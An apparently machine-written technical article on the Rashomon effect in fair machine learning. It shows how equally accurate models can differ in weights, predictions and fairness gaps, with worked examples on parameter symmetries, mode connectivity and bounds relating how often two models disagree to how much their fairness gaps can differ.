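# The Rashomon effect in fair learning: how models with near-identical predictions can differ in weights and fairness

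## Equally good models, and three ways to compare them

In machine learning, the Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. A model is a rule that turns facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, into a prediction, such as whether the applicant will repay. Training selects one rule from a large family by testing candidates on past cases with known outcomes. When many rules do nearly as well as the best one, the data don't determine which one to choose. Fair machine learning studies how predictions affect different groups of people, so it matters to the field whether choosing a different rule also changes who gets a loan or who leaves prison early.

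### The name and the set

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same violent crime. In the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) applied it to data analysis. His example was an analyst who wants the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest but differ in which variables appear important. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time from new random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Programmers now control such reruns with a random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as starting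 weights and data order.

Breiman was not the first to notice this effect. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's essay quotes a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warn that data often point almost equally to several models. Rudin traces the effect largely to noise, meaning that cases with identical recorded data can have different outcomes. Such cases are common in lending and criminal justice. The effect may be weaker in image recognition, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

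Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven kinds of model to loan-default data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The models, which included random forests, a neural network and logistic regression, all had test accuracy between about 70% and 74%, but they relied on different variables. When the researchers scrambled a measure of revolving debt, the loss of the logistic regression rose by 23%, while that of a two-layer additive model did not change.

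The formal version needs an error measure. Let H be the class of models under consideration and L(h) the share of training cases that model h labels wrongly. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the model h₀ in H with the smallest L. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε }

The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is within a tolerance ε of the reference model's error. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), ε typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this set the ε-level set. They argue against setting ε to zero because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may do better in deployment, and they advise making ε large enough that the set probably contains the model that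 would do best there.

The reference can be a model already in use instead of the ERM model. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) start from an existing benchmark, such as a bank's current credit score, and admit any model whose loss exceeds the benchmark's by no more than a chosen percentage. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), who reviewed 80 papers for *Systemizing Multiplicity*, find the usual definition too narrow because much of the work fixes one model class and one cleaned dataset, while developers also choose how to collect and clean the data. Their definition counts two models as equally good if they are close on every performance metric the developer cares about.

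### The baseline and the interventions

Fairness papers also use "ERM" more loosely. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for models "without any fairness design". These are the baselines that developers train for accuracy alone and compare with fairness-trained models. A baseline's error is rarely proven to be the minimum, because training a neural network ends at a low-error solution without establishing that no better one exists. Such proof can be hard to obtain even for simple point-scoring systems. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from RisCanvi, a risk tool in Catalan prisons, and ran their solver for four hours per random seed without reaching a certified optimum. A baseline is therefore one of many good models, and another seed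 may well produce a different one.

A fairness intervention is a change to the data, the training or the outputs that is meant to reduce a gap between groups. A developer can change the data by reweighting the examples so that some count for more. Wang and colleagues describe a method that sets these weights by their effect on fairness and accuracy in a validation set. Interventions in training usually minimize error subject to a fairness constraint. Coston and colleagues instead minimize the gap subject to a limit on error, which amounts to searching within the Rashomon set. They argue that a lender can more easily name a tolerable default rate than a tolerable difference in scores between groups. Post-processing changes the outputs without changing the trained model, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

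### Four fairness measures from one table

A fairness gap is the difference between groups in some rate computed from a model's predictions. There are many such rates, and the same model can have a small gap in one and a large gap in another. Suppose a bank scores 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and later learns whether each would have repaid a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
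| Would repay, approved | 54 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 10 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 32 | 54 |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates. The bank approves 62 people in group A and 36 in group B, a gap of 26 percentage points.

Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay, the same share get a loan in each group. This share, called the true positive rate, is 54 of 60 (90%) in group A and 30 of 40 (75%) in group B, so the gap is 15 points.

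Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. The bank wrongly approves 8 of 40 (20%) in group A and 6 of 60 (10%) in group B, a gap of 10 points in the false positive rate. To get one number, Singh and Castillo take the larger of the two error-rate gaps, here 15 points.

Wang and colleagues' main measure is maximum utility disparity (MUD), the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups. For regression, where the prediction is a quantity instead of a label, they use the difference in mean squared error. The bank's predictions are right for 86 people in group A and 84 in group B, which gives a MUD of 2 points.

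The same predictions have a gap of 26 points or 2 points, depending on the measure. Part of the 26-point gap comes from the difference in repayment rates. A perfect model would approve exactly the 60 and the 40 who would repay, which would give it a demographic parity gap of 20 points and gaps of zero on the other three measures. Singh and Castillo make this point about recidivism, where base rates often differ between groups and demographic parity can be the wrong test.

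If the bank could find another model that served its purpose about as well with a smaller gap, that model would be a less discriminatory alternative. Coston and colleagues explain that these alternatives matter legally because, in several domains, an institution whose decisions fall more heavily on one group has to justify them by business necessity. That justification is hard to defend once an auditor has produced a less discriminatory alternative.

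### Weights, predictions and gaps

Two models can be close or far apart at three levels. The lowest is the weights. To compare them, a researcher lists all the parameters of each model in one long vector and computes the cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two parameter vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are orthogonal. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare fairness-trained models with their baseline. It works only for models of the same architecture, since a random forest and a neural network have no matching lists of parameters. It also compares only the parameters, not the functions they compute. *ElliCE* (2026) defines the Rashomon set over parameter vectors but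 describes the corresponding functions as "potentially distinct", because different weights can compute the same function.

The middle level of comparison is predictions, where two measures are easily confused. Accuracy measures how well each model's predictions match the true outcomes. Prediction agreement is the share of cases to which two models give the same label, and the disagreement rate is one minus this share. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which deals with medical diagnosis, describes the difference between accuracy and agreement as one between correctness and consistency.

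The top-level comparison is between the two models' fairness gaps, calculated with the same measure on the same people.

### Equal accuracy is a weaker claim than agreement

With only two possible labels, two models disagree on a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 15% of cases disagree on 30% of cases if their mistakes never overlap, and on none if they make the same mistakes. Marx and colleagues state that, in general, a model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the reference model on at most 2L(h₀) + ε of the training cases.

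The bank's predictions are wrong for 30 of the 200 applicants (15%). A second model could produce the same table but be wrong about 30 other applicants. Its accuracy and all four gaps would be identical, yet 60 applicants (30%) would get a different prediction if the bank switched models.

Inferring similar accuracy from similar predictions is much safer than the reverse. If two models agree on 95% of cases, their accuracies differ by at most 5 percentage points, because only the remaining 5% can contribute to the difference.

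Marx and colleagues built a small example with 100 points in four clusters of 25, arranged so that no straight line separates the two classes. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, and each gets a different cluster wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and the label of every point depends on which of the four is chosen. The researchers also used a dataset about COMPAS, a recidivism risk score that US courts use, to search for the competing model that disagreed most with the most accurate linear model. One that was only 1% less accurate gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

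Singh and Castillo got a milder result in Catalonia. They collected 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy and similarly small error-rate gaps, and found that two systems drawn at random gave the same label to a random person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set, but the points they assigned to the same facts varied widely. Marx and colleagues had looked for the worst competitor, whereas Singh and Castillo averaged over a pool. The pool was also more restricted, because every system in it had to keep gaps small and could not lower a person's risk score for an adverse fact. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements helped make the systems' errors overlap, so that they disagreed mostly about people near the cut-off.

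They also proved a minimum for the average agreement in a pool. For models with 15% error, the minimum is 70% with two models and rises toward 74.5% as the pool grows, because many models cannot all make their mistakes on different people. This guarantee is weak, so anyone who wants to know whether two equally accurate models agree has to count how often their predictions match.

### Different predictions, or the same predictions by different routes

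Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that this makes decisions hard to justify. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan has trouble explaining why it relied on this model when an equally accurate one would have approved the application.

Procedural multiplicity means that models reach the same predictions by different internal processes. Marx and colleagues illustrate it with two classifiers that label every training point identically but differ in which of two variables matters more. Black and colleagues define it by differences in the decision surface, the boundary a model draws between classes across all possible inputs. Under this definition, different weights alone don't establish procedural multiplicity. If the boundaries differ, the models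 will disagree on some possible input, even if the data contain no such case. These disagreements can appear under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained and tested on.

Researchers have added further kinds of multiplicity. One, listed in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), is fairness multiplicity, in which equally good models satisfy different fairness criteria, or the same criterion to different degrees. Ganesh and colleagues give a general definition that covers all the kinds, in which two models exhibit multiplicity if they are close on the chosen performance metrics but differ by more than a set threshold on some other metric.

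That template lets us ask when a small value of one distance between two models forces a small value of another. We consider four distances: one minus the cosine similarity of the models' weights, their disagreement rate, the difference in their accuracy, and the difference in their fairness gaps. A low disagreement rate forces similar accuracy, but not the reverse. The remaining questions are whether similar weights imply similar predictions or vice versa, how tightly a low disagreement rate limits the difference in fairness gaps, and how large that difference can be when the models share only their accuracy.

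## How different weights can give the same predictions

Two neural networks can make identical predictions with very different weights, because many settings of the weights usually compute the same function. Two models whose weight vectors point in almost the same direction can also label many people differently. Examples small enough to check by hand show both.

### Reordering and rescaling neurons

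A simple neural network has a layer of hidden neurons between its inputs and its output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by an outgoing weight and adds up the products to get the output. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum, but the first example leaves biases out.

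Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. One neuron has incoming weights (3, 0) and outgoing weight 1. The other has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 2. Together they compute

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 · ReLU(3x₁) + 2 · ReLU(x₂)

With the incoming weights listed first, the weight vector is (3, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2).

Swapping the two neurons gives the weight vector (0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1). The network then adds the same terms in the opposite order, so its output is the same for every input. But the dot product of the two weight vectors is 4 and each has a squared length of 15, so their cosine similarity is 4/15, or about 0.27.

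ReLU also allows rescaling. Multiplying a number by 3 before applying ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by 3 afterwards, so ReLU(3x₁) equals 3 · ReLU(x₁). Dividing the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 therefore leaves the function unchanged. The new vector is (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2), and its cosine similarity with the original is 11/15, or about 0.73.

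The two changes can also be combined. Swapping the neurons, multiplying the incoming weights (3, 0) by 10 and dividing the matching outgoing weight by 10 gives (0, 1, 30, 0, 2, 0.1). The cosine similarity with the original weights falls to about 0.02, and a larger factor would bring it arbitrarily close to zero, even though both networks compute the same function.

Changes like these, which alter a network's weights but leave its output unchanged for every input, are called parameter symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of common network components. Neurons can be reordered in any layer where they all apply the same function, but whether they can be rescaled depends on the function. Tanh, an S-shaped function, doesn't allow rescaling, but because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and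 outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. In a bias-free tanh network with one hidden layer, flipping every neuron this way reverses the sign of every weight, so the original and flipped weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −1 even though both networks compute the same function.

With some components, weights can change without a compensating change elsewhere. Batch normalization, a common step that standardizes a layer's values, cancels any positive rescaling of the weights that feed into it. Softmax, which turns a score for each class into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights of every class does not change the probabilities.

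### The freedom in attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a larger symmetry in their attention layers. An attention layer decides how much each position in a sequence should draw on every other position. It multiplies the data by one weight matrix, W_Q, to get "queries", and by another, W_K, to get "keys". The dot product of a query and a key then determines how much attention one position pays to another. Only these dot products matter, so a change to the queries can cancel a change to the keys. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K gᵀ gives

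(Q W_Q g⁻¹)(K W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = Q W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ Kᵀ = (Q W_Q)(K W_K)ᵀ

where Q and K are the input data. The simplest case doubles every query weight and halves every key weight, but g can also rotate and mix the dimensions. If queries and keys have 64 dimensions, g has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them works. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar freedom between the matrix that produces the values to pass on and the matrix that combines them into the output. Most transformers also run several attention "heads" side by side, and these can change places just as neurons can. Twelve heads have about 479 million possible orders.

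### How many versions there are

Reordering a network's neurons, along with their weights, is enough to create an enormous number of duplicates, which have different weight matrices but make the same predictions. One hidden layer of 128 neurons can be ordered in 128! ways, or about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*). For ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at 10 to the power of 55,109, compared with an upper estimate of 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. The random seed determines which of these duplicates a training run ends up near.

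If reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, a researcher could correct for both and attribute any remaining difference in weights to a difference between the functions. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign flips. For ReLU networks, which are more complicated, Deng and colleagues proved that reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth transformations that preserve the function at every setting of the weights.

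Even after correcting for the order and scale of neurons, some ReLU networks have weights that can change without affecting predictions. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several ways this happens. If a neuron's sum is negative for every input, the neuron always outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active for the same input, the weight between them can also vary. In experiments on randomly initialized networks, the estimated chance of having no such hidden symmetries fell toward zero as networks got deeper and rose toward one as the layers and the input got wider together. Correcting for order and scale is therefore more likely to be enough in a wide, shallow network than in a deep, narrow one.

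### Similar weights, different predictions

Symmetries explain why models with a low cosine similarity can still make the same predictions, but models with a high cosine similarity can also make different ones. Suppose a linear classifier approves an applicant when 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 1 is above zero. Changing the bias from −1 to 1 changes the parameter vector from (10, 10, −1) to (10, 10, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 199/201, or about 0.99. But the cut-off for x₁ + x₂ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so the model now approves applicants between those values, whom it previously refused.

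The share of applicants on whom the two models disagree depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the models disagree on about 6% of applicants. If the standard deviation is 0.05, most applicants lie close to the boundary and the models disagree on 84%. The weights, and hence the cosine similarity, are the same in both cases.

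Two models can make different decisions even if their parameters have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, because cosine similarity compares the directions of the parameter vectors and not their lengths. For example, a logistic regression might give an applicant a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of repayment. Multiplying all its parameters by 10 raises the score to 5 and the predicted chance to 99%. Both models predict repayment if the cut-off is 50%, but a lender that requires at least 80% would refuse the applicant under the original model and approve them under the rescaled one.

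In a network with biases, rescaling can move the 50% boundary as well. The network ReLU(x) − 1 gives a positive output when x is above 1. If its incoming weight, outgoing weight and output bias all double, it computes 2 · ReLU(2x) − 2, which is positive when x is above 0.5. The boundary moves because the input is multiplied by both doubled weights, while the bias doubles only once. The two models therefore give different labels to everyone with x between 0.5 and 1, even though their parameter vectors point in the same direction.

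A guarantee that runs from weights to predictions needs the actual distance between the parameter vectors and some knowledge of the scores. For linear models, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|score₁(x) − score₂(x)| ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ · ‖(x, 1)‖

where the extra 1 stands for the bias. Only people whose original score is within that bound of the cut-off can get a different label. In the bias example the distance is 2 and every score rises by exactly 2, so only people who had scored between −2 and 0 are affected. In deeper networks each layer can amplify the change from the layer before, and the corresponding bounds quickly become too loose to be useful.

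### Networks from different random starts

Well before fairness researchers compared models in this way, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan measured both cosine similarity of weights and disagreement between predictions in *Deep Ensembles* (2019). They wanted to know why averaging the predictions of several networks, each trained from its own random starting weights, works so well. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They trained three convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The small one had 64% test accuracy, the medium one 71%, and the third, a ResNet20, 90%. They repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about a million images.

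Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run had largely similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from different random starts had "essentially orthogonal" weights, and their predictions differed much more, though less than if their errors had been unrelated. A formula in the paper implies that networks with unrelated errors would disagree on about 58% of images at 64% accuracy, and on 19% at 90% accuracy.

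The researchers also tested the medium network on photographs of house numbers, which it had not trained on. They measured how far apart the predicted probabilities were using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 within a single run.

Independent random starts produce nearly orthogonal weights anyway, so orthogonality does not show that two networks predict differently. For two random vectors with n independent entries centered on zero, the cosine similarity is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.001 for a million weights. Training changes the weights, but nothing in it makes neuron 7 of one network have the same function as neuron 7 of another. By sampling around a trained network, Fort and colleagues also found models that were relatively far from it in weights but close to it in predictions.

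### Aligning neurons before comparing them

If the order of neurons is arbitrary, a better way to compare two networks is to first pair each neuron in one with its closest counterpart in the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to do this. Activation matching runs the training data through both networks and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. Weight matching needs no data and searches for the reordering of one network that brings its weights closest to the other's. The third method, which is slower, starts from weight matching and uses further training to search for a reordering that gives the average of the two networks a low error.

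Weight matching looks for the reordering with the smallest distance, which is also the one with the highest cosine similarity, because reordering a vector doesn't change its length. Finding it exactly is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. The researchers' algorithm instead fixes the order in all layers but one, finds the best pairing for that layer, then moves on to another layer and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes between seconds and a few minutes.

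Weight matching restores the original neuron order in the swapped version of the two-neuron network, which raises the cosine similarity from 0.27 to 1. It doesn't change the rescaled version, whose neurons are already in the better order, so the similarity stays at 0.73 even though the functions are identical. Putting all neurons on a common scale would fix this. For instance, if each neuron's incoming weights are scaled to length 1 and its outgoing weight is adjusted to compensate, the original and the rescaled version both become (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 2). *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) cites reordering and rescaling as reasons why comparing parameters directly is unreliable for ReLU networks, and instead compares the inputs that activate each neuron.

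Recent papers that measure the similarity between networks' weights often align the networks first. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) aligns each pair of networks by weight matching before computing the cosine similarity of their weights. It treats the result as a lower bound because the algorithm may miss the best reordering.

### Straight lines between models

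Another test asks whether the models halfway between two networks also work. Every point on the straight line between two weight vectors is itself a network, and researchers can measure its loss. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

B = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½ (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is about zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers often describe them as lying in the same basin of the loss. A symmetry can create a barrier between two networks that compute the same function. For example, averaging the weights of the two-neuron network and its swapped version gives both neurons incoming weights (1.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1.5. For the input (−1, 1), the two original networks output 2, but the averaged network outputs 0.

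*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) gives a clear example in trained networks. Konda trained 50 transformers, each with about 500,000 parameters and a different random seed, to sort elliptic curves (objects in number theory) into two types. Pairs of models agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8%. This agreement is partly due to the models' accuracy of about 99%, but they also shared mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, pairs would have disagreed on about 1.8% of cases, but they disagreed on only 0.8%.

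No pair of these near-identical models was linearly connected. At the worst point on each straight line between two models' weights, accuracy averaged about 44%, worse than a coin toss. Konda attributes this to parameter symmetries but did not align the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this drop in accuracy alignment would remove.

According to a 2021 conjecture, most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, would be linearly connected after a suitable reordering of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues supported this by finding the first zero-barrier line between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They also constructed good solutions that no reordering can connect, so the pattern depends on the training method as well as the architecture.

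Alignment works less well on ordinary networks than on very wide ones. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, measured how much the loss rises at the midpoint between two networks. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, alignment reduced the rise from 3.29 to 2.04. For ResNets eight times as wide, it reduced the rise from 2.64 to 0.51.

The same researchers also built networks with far fewer symmetries by fixing some weights of each neuron at random constants, in a different pattern for each neuron, so that no two neurons were interchangeable. Without any alignment, the midpoint loss rose by 0.93 for the ordinary ResNets and 0.03 for the wide ones. Symmetries account for much of the barrier between networks, but removing them did not bring the trained weights close together, even where the midpoint worked almost as well as the ends.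 The weights were often about as far apart as those of standard networks, which matters for anyone who uses weight distance to measure change.

For transformers, reordering neurons is not enough, as expected given that attention layers allow more kinds of weight changes that leave predictions the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) accounts for these additional symmetries and reports the first low-loss and zero-loss lines between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between vision transformers. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) develops a weight-matching method for models that route each input to a few specialized subnetworks. For linear networks, which apply no function such as ReLU between layers, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that when the weight matrices are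 invertible, reordering connects zero-loss solutions that are otherwise separate, although the connecting path need not be straight.

Aligning more than two models is harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing evidence supports only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own reordering. In the strong form, one reordering of a network would connect it to all the others. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested something close to this with sets of five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the five networks' weights in random proportions and compared the resulting model's accuracy with the networks' average accuracy. Without alignment, the averaged model was 72 percentage points less accurate. Aligning every network to one reference reduced the gap to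 26 points, and aligning all five jointly reduced it to 15. Someone who aligns several fairness-trained models to one baseline can therefore compare each with the baseline, but not necessarily with one another.

### When cosine similarity is informative

Cosine similarity is more informative when two networks start from the same weights, because their neurons then begin in the same order and at the same scale. The effect is strongest if the shared start is a partly trained network. Lion and colleagues partly trained a ResNet, made five copies and finished training each with a different data order. Averaging the five copies' weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.14 points, compared with 72 points for independent runs.

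Networks that start from the same weights can still end up far apart. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) trained two copies of the same untrained network on different parts of the data. Some simple fully connected networks ended up nearly orthogonal with almost no barrier between them, while deeper convolutional networks could have a barrier despite being much more similar in direction. Larger batches or smaller steps generally left the two networks more alike. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), which perturbs one of two runs that share a start and tracks how far they separate, describes training as highly sensitive to initial conditions. A cosine value between a fairness-trained model and its baseline, such as those Wang and colleagues report, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how both models started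 and how long they trained.

Models in the same basin don't always make the same predictions either, though they share errors more often. In sets of linearly connected ResNets, Hepburn and colleagues found that two models made the same mistake on about 20% of test images, compared with about 10% for ResNets from different starts. For networks with a single hidden layer, the figures were closer, at about 25% and 19%. Lion and colleagues showed that models in a single basin can differ considerably. On CIFAR-100, their five copies of one partly trained network averaged 73.5% accuracy individually, and pooling their predictions raised this to 75.9%, which could not have happened if all five had made the same predictions.

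Weights are easier to compare in convex models, such as logistic regression. These models have no hidden neurons to reorder, and each weight belongs to a particular input variable. Their training problem has no separate basins, and with a standard penalty on large weights it has a single best solution. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, the cosine similarity of two models' weight vectors, excluding the bias, equals the correlation between their scores.

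In the simplest case it even gives the disagreement rate. Suppose two linear classifiers have no bias and the data are spread equally in all directions around zero. The boundaries of the two models cross at the origin, and the models disagree only about cases in the wedges between them. The disagreement rate is then the angle between the weight vectors divided by 180 degrees:

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Disagreement rate |
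|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 16° | 9% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 33% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |

Real data rarely meet these conditions. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by 1,000 and can greatly change the cosine similarity, so the variables need a common scale. Duplicated information also causes problems. If a dataset contains both monthly and annual income, one model can put all its weight on the monthly figure and another on the annual figure. The two columns are identical after standardization, so the models make identical predictions even though their weights have a cosine similarity of 0. A penalty on large weights avoids this by spreading the weight over both columns. The penalty also selects a single set of weights in softmax regression, where adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the cosine similarity without changing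 the predictions.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) aims for an equally exact link between weights and predictions in a more complex class, multilinear models, which multiply and add their inputs instead of applying functions such as ReLU. Its similarity measure uses only the weights and accounts for symmetries, yet it equals the average similarity of the two models' outputs over normally distributed inputs. Loan applicants don't follow such a distribution, so two models that are close on average over it could still disagree about many actual applicants.

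For most neural networks, the best comparison using weights alone is cosine similarity after alignment, and a high value is more informative than a low one. A value near 1 shows that the alignment algorithm found a close match between the neurons, although the predictions still depend on biases, overall scale and how many people are near the cut-off. A low value might mean that the functions differ, that the algorithm missed a better reordering, or that the weights differ in a way that hardly affects the output. Counting disagreements on test cases takes less work than aligning the neurons and shows whether the predictions differ on those cases.

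## What agreement between predictions guarantees about fairness

If two models give every case in a test set the same label, they have the same fairness gaps on that test set, however different their weights are. Approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy are all calculated from a table like the bank's, which counts the people in each group by predicted label and true outcome. The weights affect this table only through the labels. Hardt, Price and Srebro, who proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and group membership. The two-neuron networks whose weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.02 therefore have identical gaps on any dataset.

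### From changed labels to changed gaps

When the labels differ on a few cases, the gaps can differ too, but only by a limited amount. Let d_a be the share of group a to whom the two models give different labels. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, point out that people on whom the models agree cancel out when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's. The change in group a's approval rate r_a is therefore

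r_a′ − r_a = (newly approved − newly refused) / (size of group a)

The newly approved and the newly refused together make up a share d_a of the group, so the approval rate changes by at most d_a. It changes by exactly that much if every changed label goes in the same direction. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two approval rates, so it changes by at most the sum of their changes:

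|gap′ − gap| ≤ |r_a′ − r_a| + |r_b′ − r_b| ≤ d_a + d_b

Researchers often report only the overall disagreement rate d. If the two groups make up shares p_a and p_b of the test set, then d = p_a d_a + p_b d_b. Let p_min be the smaller share. Then p_min (d_a + d_b) is at most d, and dividing by p_min gives

|gap′ − gap| ≤ d / p_min

The change reaches this limit when all the changed labels are in the smaller group and go in the same direction. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Fairness Auditing* to work out whom an auditor with a limited budget should check. One changed label moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the group's size, so locking in a label in the smaller group prevents a larger change than locking in one in the larger group.

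Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay. Let q_a be the share of the whole test set who are in group a and would repay, and let q_min be the smaller of q_a and q_b. The same derivation limits the change in the true positive rate gap to d / q_min. This guarantee is weaker, because q_min can't be larger than p_min. The gap in false positive rates has a matching limit, with shares computed from people who would default.

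Maximum utility disparity (MUD), the accuracy gap, has the same limit, d / p_min, because a group's accuracy also changes by at most d_a. If there are more than two groups, p_min is the smallest group's share.

The table shows the limits for two models that agree on 99% of cases, assuming that 40% of each group would repay.

| Smaller group's share of people | Largest change in demographic parity gap | Largest change in equal opportunity gap |
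|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 25 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 50 points |

### Forty changed labels

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority. Its model approves half of each group, which is 50 minority applicants and 450 others. A second model makes the same decisions except that it refuses 40 of the 50 approved minority applicants. Of those 40, 20 would have repaid and 20 would have defaulted.

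The models agree on 96% of applicants. They are equally accurate, because the second model corrects 20 of the first model's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. But the minority's approval rate falls from 50% to 10% while the majority's stays at 50%, so the demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 40 points. This is the limit, which equals the 4% disagreement rate divided by the minority's 10% share of applicants.

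Forty changed labels can also have little or no effect on the gap, depending on whose labels they are:

| The 40 changed labels | Minority approval rate | Majority approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minority refusals | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| 40 majority refusals | 50% | 45.6% | 4.4 points |
| 4 minority and 36 majority refusals | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| In each group, as many new approvals as refusals | 50% | 50% | 0 |

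If the lender reversed the decisions for 40 randomly chosen applicants, the gap would typically change by about 2 points. Disagreements between real models are less evenly spread across groups. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) found that models disagree much more about the groups they serve worst, and *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that predictions for the least represented groups change most during training.

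The effect of the 40 minority refusals also depends on the fairness measure. Suppose 50 of the 100 minority applicants would repay, and the refusals are split evenly between those who would repay and those who would default. The group's true positive rate falls by 20/50, or 40 points, and its false positive rate falls by the same amount because 20 of the 50 who would default no longer get loans. The accuracy gap does not change, because the 20 new mistakes and the 20 corrections cancel out within the group. A developer who looked only at agreement, accuracy and MUD would miss the change.

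Switching from the second model back to the first changes the same 40 labels and closes a 40-point gap. A fairness intervention can therefore leave 96% of the baseline's predictions unchanged and still make a large difference to fairness.

### Agreement with an unfair model

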